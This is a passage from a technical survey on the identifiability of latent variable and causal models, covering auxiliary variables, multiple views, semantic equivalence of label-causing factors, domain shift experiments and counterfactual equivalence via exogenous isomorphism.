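If T is identified only up to a linear map, how much remains unknown about the latent variables depends on what T contains. If there are two latent variables with normal distributions and u changes only their means, T(z) is (z₁, z₂). Three values of u are then enough for the theorem to apply, but it identifies the variables only up to a linear map that may mix them.

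If the variables are independent for each u and both their means and their variances change, T(z) is (z₁, z₂, z₁², z₂²), and the theorem needs five values of u. A new coordinate w must then be a weighted sum of these four terms plus a constant, and so must w². This means w cannot contain z₁² or z₂², because w² would then contain a fourth power, and it cannot contain both z₁ and z₂, because w² would then contain their product. So w must be one of the old variables, rescaled and shifted, which is element-wise recovery.

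The iVAE uses one auxiliary variable for all the latent variables. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) instead gives each source its own auxiliary variable, and requires that no other source or auxiliary variable improves the prediction of that source. This condition is stronger than independence given a shared auxiliary variable, but weaker than full independence between the pairs of sources and their auxiliary variables.

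All these theorems assume unlimited data. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) estimate latent values from finite, noisy samples in several domains. Their method pools information across domains without explicitly modelling each latent distribution, but it assumes linear mixing by a matrix with orthogonal columns, a known causal graph and known intervention targets.

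### Several views of the same case

A second kind of extra data consists of several views of each case, such as an image and its caption. The views share one latent value but have different generators. The map between two models must now send that value to the same place whichever view one looks at, so the indeterminacy set is

A(F¹) ∩ A(F²) ∩ A(P)

where F¹ and F² are the generator classes for the two views. If the first class allows the latent variables to be rescaled but not swapped, and the second allows them to be swapped but not rescaled, the two views together allow neither. Extra environments add restrictions on the latent distributions, and extra views add restrictions on the generators. Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest combining a small set of clinical measurements, modelled with a restrictive generator, with genomic data that need a flexible one. The first view would fix the coordinates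 for both.

The theorem requires every view to determine the whole latent value. If wall colour is one of the latent variables, a caption that omits it does not meet this condition.

Some extra information is not an extra view in this sense. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (Zhang, Li and Zheleva, 2025) presents GraCE-VAE, a system for gene experiments. Its encoder, the part that estimates latent values from data, also receives a network of known biological interactions. The generator does not use this network, so, as the paper states, GraCE-VAE has the same identifiability guarantee as the earlier model it builds on. The network can improve the estimates, but it does not exclude any of the models that fit perfectly.

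### When only one model is left

An equivalence class of models may have a single member, as it does with three schools and known averages. The conclusion often drawn from results like these, that data can recover only an equivalence class, is trivially true and does not mean that several models must remain.

Reparameterisations of the one remaining model fit the data just as well as it does, so only the modeller's assumptions exclude them.

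Xi and Bloem-Reddy give two ways to reach a unique model while keeping flexible nonlinear generators. One is to fix the latent distributions, as in the example of the schools. For densities of the iVAE's form with a fixed T, this requires K + 1 environments whose weights vary in K independent directions, and T must give different results for different latent values. The modeller can learn the latent distributions first, but must then fix them for the rest of training.

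The other restricts the generator to monotone triangular maps. With two variables, these have the form

X₁ = f₁(Z₁) and X₂ = f₂(Z₁, Z₂)

where f₁ increases with Z₁, and f₂ increases with Z₂ for every value of Z₁. The latent distribution can be any fixed distribution whose density is positive everywhere, and a single environment is enough. The restriction costs nothing in fit if the observed distribution also has a positive density everywhere, because exactly one triangular map of this kind carries the first distribution to the second. Undoing one such map after applying another gives a third map of the same kind. The only one that carries a distribution to itself is the identity, so nothing else remains in the intersection. If the modeller learns the latent distributions but requires the variables to be independent, recovery is element-wise instead of unique.

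### Discovered coordinates and chosen ones

A unique solution may still not be the true one. For height and weight, with two independent standard normals as the latent distribution, the triangular form gives the same two rival solutions as the Darmois construction. The unique solution is height and relative weight if height comes first, and weight and relative height if weight comes first. The uniqueness theorem holds for each ordering, and the data do not favour either. The triangular form is therefore a convention unless there are independent reasons to think that nature generates height first and then weight given height.

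Frozen distributions raise the same problem less obviously. With a single environment and a flexible enough generator, freezing the wrong distribution may not worsen the fit. For example, if the true latent variable is skewed and the frozen distribution is Gaussian, the generator can map each percentile of the Gaussian to the same percentile of the true variable and fit the data perfectly. The learned variable is then a distorted version of the true one.

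Data from several environments can reveal some mistaken assumptions. Suppose the modeller freezes the school averages at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the science school's true average is (0.6, 0.8). In the frozen model, the best guess from a student's abilities about whether the student came from the language school or the science school would be right 76% of the time. In reality it would be right only 67% of the time, because the two schools are more alike. An invertible change of coordinates loses no information, so it cannot alter this percentage. No generator can therefore make the frozen model fit, and with enough data the modeller would notice the mismatch.

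Other mistakes do not affect the model's fit. Suppose the true averages are (0, 0) for the ordinary school, (0.6, 0.8) for the language school and (−0.8, 0.6) for the science school. These are the frozen averages rotated by about 53 degrees, so the model still fits perfectly. But the coordinate labelled verbal ability is 0.6 times verbal ability plus 0.8 times mathematical ability. In effect, it measures whatever distinguishes the language school from the ordinary one.

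So data from several environments can expose wrong assumptions about how the latent distributions differ from each other, but not an error that amounts to the same change of coordinates in every environment. Freezing the latent distributions recovers the true coordinates if the frozen distributions are the true ones, which requires knowledge from outside the data. Otherwise it gives a shared convention, which can still be useful because two laboratories that use the same frozen distributions will obtain the same latent values. Xi and Bloem-Reddy therefore recommend publishing the frozen values with the results, but they leave open how best to choose them.

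### Other assumptions, other targets

*On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) restates a 2022 result by Kivva and co-workers that does not require environment labels, which are often unavailable. If the latent distribution is a mixture of finitely many Gaussians and the generator is continuous, piecewise linear and invertible on its outputs, then both are identifiable up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). The 2026 paper extends the approach to time series that switch between regimes.

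*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) achieves element-wise recovery without labels and without assuming that the latent variables are independent or that each observed variable depends on only a few of them. It assumes instead that the latent variables influence the observed ones in sufficiently different ways. Among the models that fit the data, the method chooses the one whose table of sensitivities spans the largest volume, subject to a cap on the total sensitivity of each observed variable.

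For example, suppose four sensors have sensitivities (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) to two latent variables, and the cap is 1. If we rotate the latent coordinates by 45 degrees, every sensor responds to both variables with a sensitivity of about 0.71 in absolute value, which adds up to 1.41. To meet the cap, we must divide all the sensitivities by 1.41, which halves the volume. The unmixed coordinates therefore score better on the criterion.

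This example uses the fewest sensors allowed by the condition, which requires at least twice as many observed variables as latent ones. In Nguyen and Fu's simulations with three latent variables, the learned variables accounted for 90% of the variation in the true ones with 40 observed variables, 71% with 10 and 55% with 3. A competing method that favours sparse influences reached 80%, 75% and 58%, so the new method was ahead only with 40 observed variables. In simulated cell data with 178 genes and five regulators, the learned and true variables had a correlation close to 1, against 0.66 for the sparse method. Nguyen and Fu tuned the methods on separate data with known latent values, which a real application would not have.

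Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, change what they try to identify instead of the assumptions. They define the distance between two latent points as the length of the shortest path between them after decoding. The latent values for the observations 3 and 5 are one unit apart in the model X = 2Z and two units apart in the equivalent model X = Z', but the decoded path has length 2 in both. Angles and volumes measured through the decoder also agree across all equivalent models. The generators must be smooth and meet the same injectivity and common-image conditions as before. Syrota and colleagues note that a variational autoencoder need not be injective, although their method worked on two of them. The distances also depend on the chosen measure of length between observations. If images are compared pixel by pixel,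 a large change in background can count for more than a small change in shape.

Yes-or-no data mostly fall outside the intersection theorem. Three questions, for example, have eight possible patterns of answers, so the observed distribution has only seven free parameters, while an unrestricted latent distribution has infinitely many. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study questionnaires where the probability of a "yes" is a known increasing function of a weighted sum of the latent traits plus a constant for the question. They prove that exact identifiability fails for almost every choice of weights and constants. A small change in the weights and constants can always be offset by a change in the latent distribution, even if the new distribution must match the old one in its mean, its variance and any finite number of further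 moments.

But the ambiguity is small when there are many questions. Cui and Xu prove that, under regularity conditions, the largest difference between two equivalent sets of parameters is at most C exp(−c(log p)²), where p is the number of questions and C and c are constants. The bound shrinks faster than any inverse power of p. If both constants were 1, which the theorem does not guarantee, it would be about 0.005 for 10 questions and less than a billionth for 100. The errors in the estimated parameters and latent distribution can therefore shrink to zero as the numbers of people and questions grow together, although no finite questionnaire identifies the parameters exactly. The bound treats rotated versions of the traits as the same, so a longer test does not help the counsellor who cannot tell two moderate talents from one great one.

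## Semantic equivalence in models of inputs and labels

A label, like extra environments and extra views, can narrow the set of equivalent models if it depends on only some of the latent variables. In the photographs of desks and beds, for example, the label y depends on the shape s but not on the background v. If a modeller mixes the background into the shape, the label rule has to remove it, which is impossible from the mixture alone. Liu and colleagues used this observation to give what they believed was the first proof that data from a single training environment can identify the latent cause of a label.

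### The model and its reparameterisations

Liu and colleagues' causal semantic generative model has three parts: a joint distribution p(s, v), called the prior, an image mechanism p(x | s, v) and a label mechanism p(y | s). The prior can make shape and background strongly dependent, as when most desks stand in offices. They assume that only the prior changes between environments. In a student residence, for example, many desks stand in bedrooms, but cameras work the same way and photographers label desks the same way as elsewhere.

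A reparameterisation from one such model to another is an invertible map Φ, continuous in both directions, that sends each pair (s, v) to a new pair (s′, v′). Write Φ_S for the part of its output that serves as the new s. The map has to meet three conditions:

1. The pushforward of the first prior under Φ is the second prior.
2. The image mechanisms match: p(x | s, v) = p′(x | Φ(s, v)).
3. The label mechanisms match: p(y | s) = p′(y | Φ_S(s, v)) for every v.

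By the same substitution argument as before, the two models then give the same distribution of images and labels. Φ preserves the semantics if Φ_S(s, v) does not depend on v. Two models are semantically equivalent if such a map connects them.

Suppose the shape s and the background v are single numbers. The map (s, v) → (2s, v + s) preserves the semantics, because the new shape is the old shape in different units. The new label rule halves its input and then applies the old rule. The new background coordinate contains some information about shape, but the definition permits this.

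The map (s, v) → (s + v, v) does not preserve the semantics. It gives the same new shape value, 3, to an object of shape 1 in front of background 2 and an object of shape 3 in front of background 0. If the photographer labels shapes 1 and 3 differently, no function of the new shape value alone can reproduce both labels. The old shape can be recovered as s′ − v′, but the label mechanism does not receive v′. The map therefore breaks condition 3, and the resulting model would not fit the labels.

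This depends on the labels being informative enough. Suppose s has two coordinates, the length of the object and the height of its legs, and the photographer uses only the length. Then a map that adds v to the leg height and leaves everything else unchanged meets all three conditions. The resulting model fits perfectly, but one of its two "shape" coordinates depends on the background.

### How semantic equivalence differs from related goals

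Semantic equivalence has little to do with statistical independence. In the earlier example, replacing the background with a factor for "usual room or not" makes the two factors independent. This preserves the semantics because it does not change the shape.

Another description keeps the room but replaces the shape with whether the object is in its usual room. This change is also invertible, since an office that contains its usual object contains a desk. The two factors are again independent, because nine in ten objects are in their usual room, whether that room is an office or a bedroom. But we now cannot learn anything about the object from the factor that should represent shape unless we also know the room. Only the first description keeps the meaning of s, although both have independent factors.

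Disentanglement is stronger than semantic equivalence because it also requires that the learned v not depend on the true s. The map (2s, v + s) is allowed under semantic equivalence but violates this requirement. Semantic equivalence means that s is recovered block-wise, but it does not guarantee the same for v.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar guarantee without any labels. The data are pairs of an image and an altered copy, which might be cropped or recoloured, for example. The paper uses "content" for the latent variables that the alterations never change and "style" for those that may change. Its symbol for style, s, corresponds to v here. The paper allows content to cause style but not the reverse.

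If every style variable has some chance of changing, a generative model that fits the pairs perfectly recovers the content up to an invertible map. The proof is by contradiction. If the learned content depended on style, it would differ between the two images in some pairs. The same result holds for an encoder that learns to give both images the same code while spreading the codes as evenly as possible. This training method is close to contrastive learning, a common way to train image models without labels.

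Liu and colleagues therefore define the protected factor as whatever causes the label, while von Kügelgen and colleagues define it as whatever the alterations leave unchanged. The second definition can select a factor other than the intended one. In rendered scenes containing seven classes of object, using small crops alone produced a code that predicted the background colour perfectly but the object's class with only 14% accuracy, no better than guessing. After the team added colour distortion, the code predicted the class perfectly and explained only 2% of the variation in background colour. To make shape the content, researchers have to know in advance which alterations disturb everything except shape.

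Theory and experiment agreed better in simulations with five content and five style variables, where the learned code explained at least 98% of the variation in content. When content caused style, the code also explained 80% of the variation in style. Some of that 80% is unavoidable, because a variable's causes help to predict it.

Later papers examine what this kind of recovery leaves open. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) points out that mixtures of the content coordinates can remain observationally equivalent even if the modeller requires those coordinates to be conditionally independent. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) uses several domains instead of altered copies. It recovers content and style without assuming that the latent components are statistically independent, but requires the distribution of styles to differ enough between domains.

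### Why a perfect fit keeps the background out of the shape

Liu and colleagues assume that the image is X = f(s, v) + μ, where μ is noise independent of s and v. For a categorical label, g(s) is the list of probabilities of the possible labels. They also assume that f is bijective, so every noise-free image comes from exactly one pair (s, v), and that g is injective, so different shapes have different label probabilities. They further assume bounds on the derivatives of f and g and on the logarithm of the prior.

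Under these assumptions, any two models that reproduce the distribution of images and labels exactly are semantically equivalent. One version of the theorem holds in the limit where the noise vanishes. The other allows noise of any size if both models use the same noise distribution. Its proof has four steps.

Adding independent noise to images blurs their distribution, an operation called convolution. The Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies, turns convolution into multiplication. Dividing the transform of the observed distribution by the transform of the noise distribution therefore recovers the transform of the clean distribution. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the divisor at frequency t is exp(−σ²t²/2), which becomes small but never reaches zero. The theorem allows the divisor to be zero at isolated frequencies, but not across a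 whole band. Two models with the same noise distribution and the same distribution of observed images therefore have the same distribution of clean images.

To match the latent values, let Φ = f′⁻¹∘f, the same kind of map as in the intersection theorem. This map makes the image mechanisms match, and it carries the first prior to the second because the distributions of clean images agree.

**Remove the noise from the labels.** Consider the density of an image multiplied by the probability that its label is "desk". This is a blurred version of the same product for clean images, so the same division removes the noise. Both models have the same density of clean images, so we can cancel it wherever it is positive. What remains is that both models assign the same label probabilities to every clean image:

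g(s) = g′(Φ_S(s, v))

The left side does not contain v, so the right side cannot change when v does. Since g′ is injective (it never gives two inputs the same output), Φ_S(s, v) cannot change with v either, which is what semantic equivalence means.

The first two steps don't use the labels and would allow Φ to mix shape and background in any way. The last two exclude such mixing, but they also show that the result is narrow. If g is injective, s contains the same information as the label probabilities g(s), so the recovered "semantic factor" is the list of label probabilities for the clean image, in other coordinates. A feature of the desk that never affects what the photographer calls it cannot be part of s.

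### Testing the premises

A close-up that shows no background breaks bijectivity, because the same image could come from an office or a bedroom. Liu and colleagues also used only 150 latent dimensions in an experiment with 784-pixel images, and a smooth function of 150 numbers cannot produce every combination of 784 pixel values. They respond that realistic images lie on a surface of much lower dimension within the space of all images, so f only has to be bijective onto that surface.

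The requirement that the noise be known is also a substantive restriction. The same data can be split into signal and noise in several ways, and dividing by the transform of the wrong noise distribution gives the wrong distribution of clean images. Liu and colleagues consider this a minor difficulty, since noise is easier to model than f and matters less when it is weak.

The bound on the prior excludes the case in which every desk is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom. In that case, the labels might name the furniture or the room, and no amount of data from this environment could show which. If one object in ten is in the unusual room, a model that bases its labels on the room mislabels one picture in ten, so it fits worse than the true model. Read literally, the condition also excludes the Gaussian prior used in the experiments, because the logarithm of a Gaussian density falls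 without limit in the tails. But the proof for known noise only requires the density to be positive, so that it cancels in the third step.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it applies even when a positive density is extremely small. If one object in a million is in the unusual room, a collection of ten thousand photographs will probably contain no such object, and the model that relies on the room would then look just as good as the true one.

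The proof also requires that there be no arrow from v to y. If the label rule took the background as an input too, it could calculate s′ − v′, and the forbidden map would fit perfectly. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why their theorem does not contradict the impossibility result of Locatello and colleagues, which treats all latent variables alike. One is the missing arrow, and the other is that the theorem recovers s only as a whole. Whether the arrow is really missing depends on how people label. A photographer who cannot make out a dark shape may call it a bed because it is in a bedroom, in which case the background affects the label.

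*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that, in its model, the features with a stable relation to the label are unidentifiable if the environments do not differ. This does not conflict with the finding that a single environment can be enough in the model of Liu and colleagues, because the two models have different causal graphs. In the first, the label influences the misleading features, as when a hospital marks a scan after the diagnosis. The mark then helps to predict the recorded diagnosis even when everything else about the scan is known. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known, so a model that mixes it in predicts less well.

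### Fewer dimensions than classes

If g is continuous as well as injective, s can have at most K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of classes. Liu and colleagues do not mention this limit. The output g(s) is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1, so K − 1 of them determine the last, and g maps the space of shapes into a space of K − 1 dimensions. Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain implies that a continuous function cannot map a region into a space of lower dimension without sending two points to the same point, which injectivity rules out.

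For desks and beds, this limits s to one dimension. If s had two shape coordinates, some pairs of shapes would have to share the same probability of "desk", just as some pairs of places on a map must share the same altitude. The label could not distinguish between those shapes, so the background could affect the model's shape coordinates. If the label consists of measured quantities instead of a class, the same argument limits the dimension of s to the number of quantities measured.

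The experiments exceeded this limit. Liu and colleagues gave s 50 dimensions to distinguish two digits, where the theorem allows one, and 256 dimensions for a collection of photographs with 12 classes, where it allows 11. In the digit model, the label probability depends on a single weighted sum of the 50 coordinates, so background information could enter in the other 49 directions without affecting any label. The first three steps of the proof still hold in such a model. They guarantee that two perfect fits agree on the label probabilities of clean images, but not that s is free of v.

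### Prediction in a new environment

Liu and colleagues wanted to identify s because they wanted predictions that survive a change of environment. They prove a bound on the average squared difference between the training model's prediction and the best possible prediction in the new environment. For weak noise, and leaving out smaller terms, it is

error ≤ σ⁴ · B_f⁴ · B_g² · D

Here σ² is the total variance of the image noise. B_f is the greatest rate at which the latent values can change with the clean image, and B_g is the greatest rate at which the label probabilities can change with s. D measures how much the new prior differs from the old one, as the average squared slope of the logarithm of their ratio. Halving σ makes the bound 16 times smaller, because the prior has less effect when the image is clearer.

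For example, if s and v are standard normal, with correlation 0.9 in training and zero in the new environment, D is about 81. If the training correlation is 0.99, D is about 9,800. The bound becomes useless as the training correlation approaches 1, the case where every desk is in an office.

The bound concerns the training-environment probabilities p(y | x). An ordinary classifier that fitted those probabilities perfectly would make the same predictions as the causal model and have the same error, so the bound alone is no reason to prefer the causal model. However, the causal model adds the option of replacing the prior while keeping the two mechanisms.

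One version replaces p(s, v) with p(s)p(v), which keeps the overall frequency of each factor but drops their correlation. Suppose a blurred photograph clearly shows a bedroom, and the blur is three times as probable if the object is a desk as if it is a bed. In training, bedrooms contained nine beds for every desk, so the odds of a desk are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If desks and beds were equally common overall, the independent prior raises the probability to 75%.

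Dropping the correlation is a mistake if the new environment still has it, but the bound suggests that keeping a correlation the new environment lacks is worse. In the Gaussian example, using an independent prior when the true correlation is 0.9 gives a D of about 8.5, compared with 81 for the opposite error.

A second version, called domain adaptation, learns the new prior from unlabelled images taken in the new environment. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictions are the best possible if the training model is semantically equivalent to the truth and the new prior reproduces the new images exactly.

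### The shifted digits

The clearest test used images of handwritten 0s and 1s. In the training images, Liu and colleagues moved each 0 about five pixels to one side and each 1 about five pixels to the other, with a standard deviation of one pixel. Position then predicted the label but did not cause it. They left the digits in their original positions in one test set, and in the other they moved each digit by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two pixels. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

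| Method | No shift | Random shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.9% | 47.8% |
| Earlier causal method without a generative model (CNBB) | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| Generative model with s and v combined | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| Causal semantic generative model | 81.4% | 61.7% |
| The same with an independent prior | 82.6% | 62.3% |
| The same with adaptation | 97.6% | 72.0% |

Standard training did slightly worse than guessing. Four established adaptation methods scored between 40% and 42% on the unshifted digits, although they had access to unlabelled test images. Separating s from v raised the generative model's accuracy from 53.0% to 81.4%, so the missing arrow seems to have mattered here.

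The identifiability theorem does not explain this success. One reason is the 50 dimensions of s, and another is the training data. A rule that used only the imposed shift, with its threshold in the middle, would misclassify about one digit in 3.5 million, and there were only 12,665 training images. The sample therefore almost certainly contained no digit on the wrong side of the threshold, and could not rule out a model in which position determines the label. The theorem also requires a perfect fit to the images, but Liu and colleagues multiplied the part of the objective that rewards modelling the images by 0.0001 for the digits and by 0.00000001 for the 12-class photographs. Something in the architecture or the training procedure must have favoured digit shape.

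High accuracy also does not show that the model recovered s. The learned s could contain the digit's position in directions that the label rule ignores, without changing the accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a visualisation method to show that their models for photographs concentrated on the relevant objects, but the method does not measure how the learned s relates to the true s.

The benefit of separating the factors was also much smaller on more realistic images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. The team trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth. On cartoons, the causal model reached 84.4% and the generative model without the separation reached 84.3%, against 77.9% for standard training. Across the four styles, the separation added between 0 and 1.2 percentage points.

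Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, later found large gains without separating the factors. They trained models of the images or texts in each class and used Bayes' rule to find the most probable class. On Waterbirds, a dataset where the background usually matches the type of bird, accuracy in the worst-performing group was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. Their method beat every alternative they tested on all five benchmarks when conditions differed from those in training. Under the original conditions, however, it was less accurate on a dataset of online comments, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

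Their explanation could also account for part of the result with the digits. Once an ordinary classifier can label nearly all the training images from the background, its few remaining errors provide little training signal for learning anything else. A generative model must still model the bird. This argument concerns training on a finite sample and does not require the latent factors to be identifiable. Li, Kumar and Pathak reported accuracy but did not test whether their models recovered any latent variable.

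### Later results on what labels reveal

*Latent Causal Invariant Model* (2020) uses the same arrows as Liu and colleagues and aims for a stronger result, recovery of the label-causing variables up to reordering and a pointwise shift. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) also has latent variables that cause the labels, but obtains finer recovery by giving each observation several labels, one for each task. When there are as many tasks as latent dimensions, and further conditions prevent the tasks from being redundant, it recovers the latent variables up to reordering and scaling.

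Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, reversed the causal direction. In their model the class is chosen first, and the latent values then cluster around that class's point on a sphere. If there are enough of these points and they are sufficiently spread out, a perfectly trained ordinary classifier recovers the latent values up to a linear map. This does not imply semantic equivalence, because a linear map can mix shape with background. Liu and colleagues had argued against this causal direction when the labels are noisy observations, because it would imply that corrupting the labels in a dataset changes the objects in the pictures.

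Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, treated both directions. Where the latent variables z cause the label, they assume that each class has a score that is a weighted sum of the latent variables, and that the scores determine the label probabilities. They prove that the representation learned by an optimal classifier has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

if it has at least as many dimensions as there are independent directions in z that affect the label. The part Az contains those directions and is linear. The part ν(z) is invisible to the label rule and can be anything, including a nonlinear function of the background. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

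The limit of K − 1 applies here too, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. K classes therefore give at most K − 1 independent directions, so recovering every latent variable this way requires more classes than latent variables.

Zhou and Klindt also show how sparsity can overcome this limit. Suppose that three classes reveal two combinations of three latent variables, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, which in general do not determine all three. If at most one variable differs from zero in any observation, the values (2, 0) imply z₁ = 2, (0, 2) imply z₂ = 2, and (2, 2) imply z₃ = 2. The earlier dimension argument does not apply because it requires latent variables that can all vary at the same time. If two of them can be active together, (2, 2) might also mean that z₁ and z₂ both equal 2, and the recovery fails.

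Recent work on language models has looked for other sources of information about spurious factors. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) studies models that score answers during training, and proves identifiability results for the latent variables that are independent of a spurious factor, both with and without an observed proxy for that factor. These results would not cover the shape of the furniture in the earlier example, because shape is correlated with the room.

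*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples. It assumes that a correlation in these examples is spurious if the two factors were independent in the much broader data used for earlier training. The spurious factor is then less expected under the original model than the intended task is, so it has a larger effect on the first training updates. The broader data serve as a second environment, and the method can fail if they already contained the same correlation.

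## Reparameterisations that change causal answers and those that do not

Semantic equivalence keeps unrelated variation out of the factor that causes a label, but a causal model must also let us answer questions about experiments and individual cases. Only some reparameterisations change any of those answers. The difference is easiest to see when the causes and effects are measured and only the noise terms are hidden, so most of the examples below use that setting.

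### Three levels of agreement

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* uses an invented drug to show how far the answers to three kinds of question can diverge within a single model. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people develop.

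In the observational data, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. The drug looks effective because most patients who take it are resistant. An intervention that gave everybody the drug would leave only 25% alive, whereas withholding it from everybody would leave 40% alive. Counterfactually, only about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived with it, because nearly all of them lacked resistance.

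Two models that agree on every counterfactual also agree on every intervention. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example that asking what will happen if a price is doubled is the same as asking what would happen had the price been twice its current value. Two models that agree on every intervention also have the same observed distribution, since *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats passive observation as an intervention that changes nothing.

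The converse almost always fails, by the causal hierarchy theorem mentioned earlier. *On Pearl's Hierarchy* proves this theorem for acyclic models whose observed variables take finitely many values. For almost every such SCM (all but a set of measure zero), there is another SCM that matches it at one level and differs from it at the next. An analyst who knows something about the mechanisms as well as the data can sometimes answer questions at the next level.

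### Reversing an arrow

Let X be standard normal and let Y = 0.5X + N, where N is normal noise with variance 0.75, independent of X. Then Y has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and its correlation with X is 0.5. In a rival model, Y is standard normal and causes X, with X = 0.5Y + N′, where N′ is normal noise with variance 0.75, independent of Y. X and Y are jointly normal in both models, with the same means, variances and correlation, so their joint distribution is the same.

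When we observe X = 2, both models predict that Y is 1 on average. But if an experimenter sets X to 2, the mean of Y becomes 1 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second, because in the second model Y causes X, and changing X does not affect Y.

The rival model reparameterises the first by reflecting its noise terms. The first model can be written as X = U₁ and Y = 0.5U₁ + 0.87U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are standard normal. In the rival, the noise term for Y is 0.5U₁ + 0.87U₂ and the noise term for X is 0.87U₁ − 0.5U₂. This reflection mixes the noise of the cause with the noise of the effect. Reflections also leave the fit unchanged in factor analysis.

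The graphs X → Y and X ← Y are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same conditional independences (here, none). Allman, Rhodes and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables*, use a 1995 result of Chickering's about reversing single arrows. We can reverse an arrow between two variables without changing these independences if, apart from that arrow, the two have the same direct causes. Any two Markov equivalent graphs are connected by a series of such reversals.

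In the chain X → Y → W, for example, we can reverse the first arrow to get the fork X ← Y → W, because X has no causes and Y has none besides X. We can't reverse the second arrow first, because X is a direct cause of Y but not of W. That would give X → Y ← W, where X and W are independent, which data from the chain would contradict.

Measuring the latent variables would not remove this ambiguity. Lee and Gu (2025) point out in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* that even knowing the joint distribution of all variables, including the hidden ones, identifies the arrows only up to Markov equivalence. Extra assumptions can help, as non-Gaussian noise did for light and brightness. Experiments can also help, which is why interventional data are valuable for learning graphs among latent variables.

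### Two coins

Let X and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. In one model Y = U, and in the other Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. In both models all four combinations of X and Y are equally likely. If we set X to either value, Y is still a fair coin, and if we set Y, X is still a fair coin. The models therefore agree on the result of every possible experiment.

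If X is a treatment and Y is recovery, the treatment affects no one in the first model. In the second, it changes everyone's outcome, curing half of the patients and preventing the other half from recovering. Under either model, a trial of any size would find a 50% recovery rate in both groups. But the models disagree about what would have happened to an untreated patient who recovered (X = 0, Y = 1) if that patient had been treated. Both imply U = 1, but the patient would still have recovered under the first model and would not have recovered under the second. *Theoretical Impediments* explains that experiments cannot settle such questions because nobody can rerun the trial on the same subjects without the treatment they received.

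Knowing the causal order would not identify the counterfactuals either. If the causal graph is known and the noise terms are independent, the observed distribution determines the result of every intervention, as Chen and Du (2025) note in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*. Both coin models satisfy these conditions, with X before Y, but their counterfactuals still differ.

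### Rescaling the noise and exogenous isomorphism

Some changes to the noise variable leave causal answers unchanged. For example, if Y = X + U, we can measure the noise in units half as large, so that U′ = 2U and Y = X + U′/2. If X was 1 and Y was 2.5, the noise was 1.5 in the old units and 3 in the new ones. Had X been 2, Y would have been 3.5 in both models, since 2 + 1.5 = 2 + 3/2. Replacing the noise with its cube would also leave the answer unchanged, provided the equation for Y took the cube root.

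Chen and Du generalise this example with a relation they call exogenous isomorphism. It applies to two acyclic SCMs that have the same observed variables and share a causal order. Write fᵢ and fᵢ′ for their equations for variable i, and uᵢ for the noise term in the first model. The models are exogenously isomorphic if there is a function hᵢ for each variable such that:

1. hᵢ is a one-to-one correspondence between the noise values of the first model and those of the second.
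2. The second noise distribution is the pushforward of the first under all the hᵢ together.
3. fᵢ′(v, hᵢ(uᵢ)) = fᵢ(v, uᵢ) for all values v of the variable's causes and almost every noise value uᵢ.

Each function converts a single noise term, so it cannot mix the noise of different variables the way the reflection in the Gaussian example did. The conversion must also be the same for all values of the causes. The coin example fails this requirement because converting one model's noise to the other's leaves the coin unchanged when X = 0 and flips it when X = 1.

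Exogenous isomorphism preserves every counterfactual, which can be shown by pairing each case in the first model with the case in the second whose noise values are the converted ones. Under any intervention, the variables can be compared in causal order. If the intervention sets a variable, it has the same value in both models. If not, its causes already match, so by the third condition the variable matches too. The same argument works for several interventions on one case. Paired cases therefore have the same actual values and the same values under every intervention, and by the second condition they are equally common.

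An analyst can therefore answer counterfactual questions without knowing the true noise values. Abduction gives a noise value in one model and its converted counterpart in the other, but the conversion cancels when each model computes its prediction, so the predictions match.

Exogenous isomorphism is weaker than exact equality, as the rescaled noise shows, but slightly stronger than agreement on all counterfactuals. Suppose Y depends only on a fair coin in one model and only on a fair die in another, with Y = 1 when the die shows an even number. The models agree on every counterfactual, but the coin's two faces cannot be matched one-to-one with the die's six. Chen and Du accept the slightly stricter condition because they can check it on the equations themselves, whereas agreement on all counterfactuals refers to an endless list of statements. Narrower questions, such as what a case would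 have looked like in another domain, can be answered under weaker conditions.

### Bijective and monotonic models

So far we have compared two given models. To identify counterfactuals from data, we need assumptions under which all models that fit them are exogenously isomorphic to each other.

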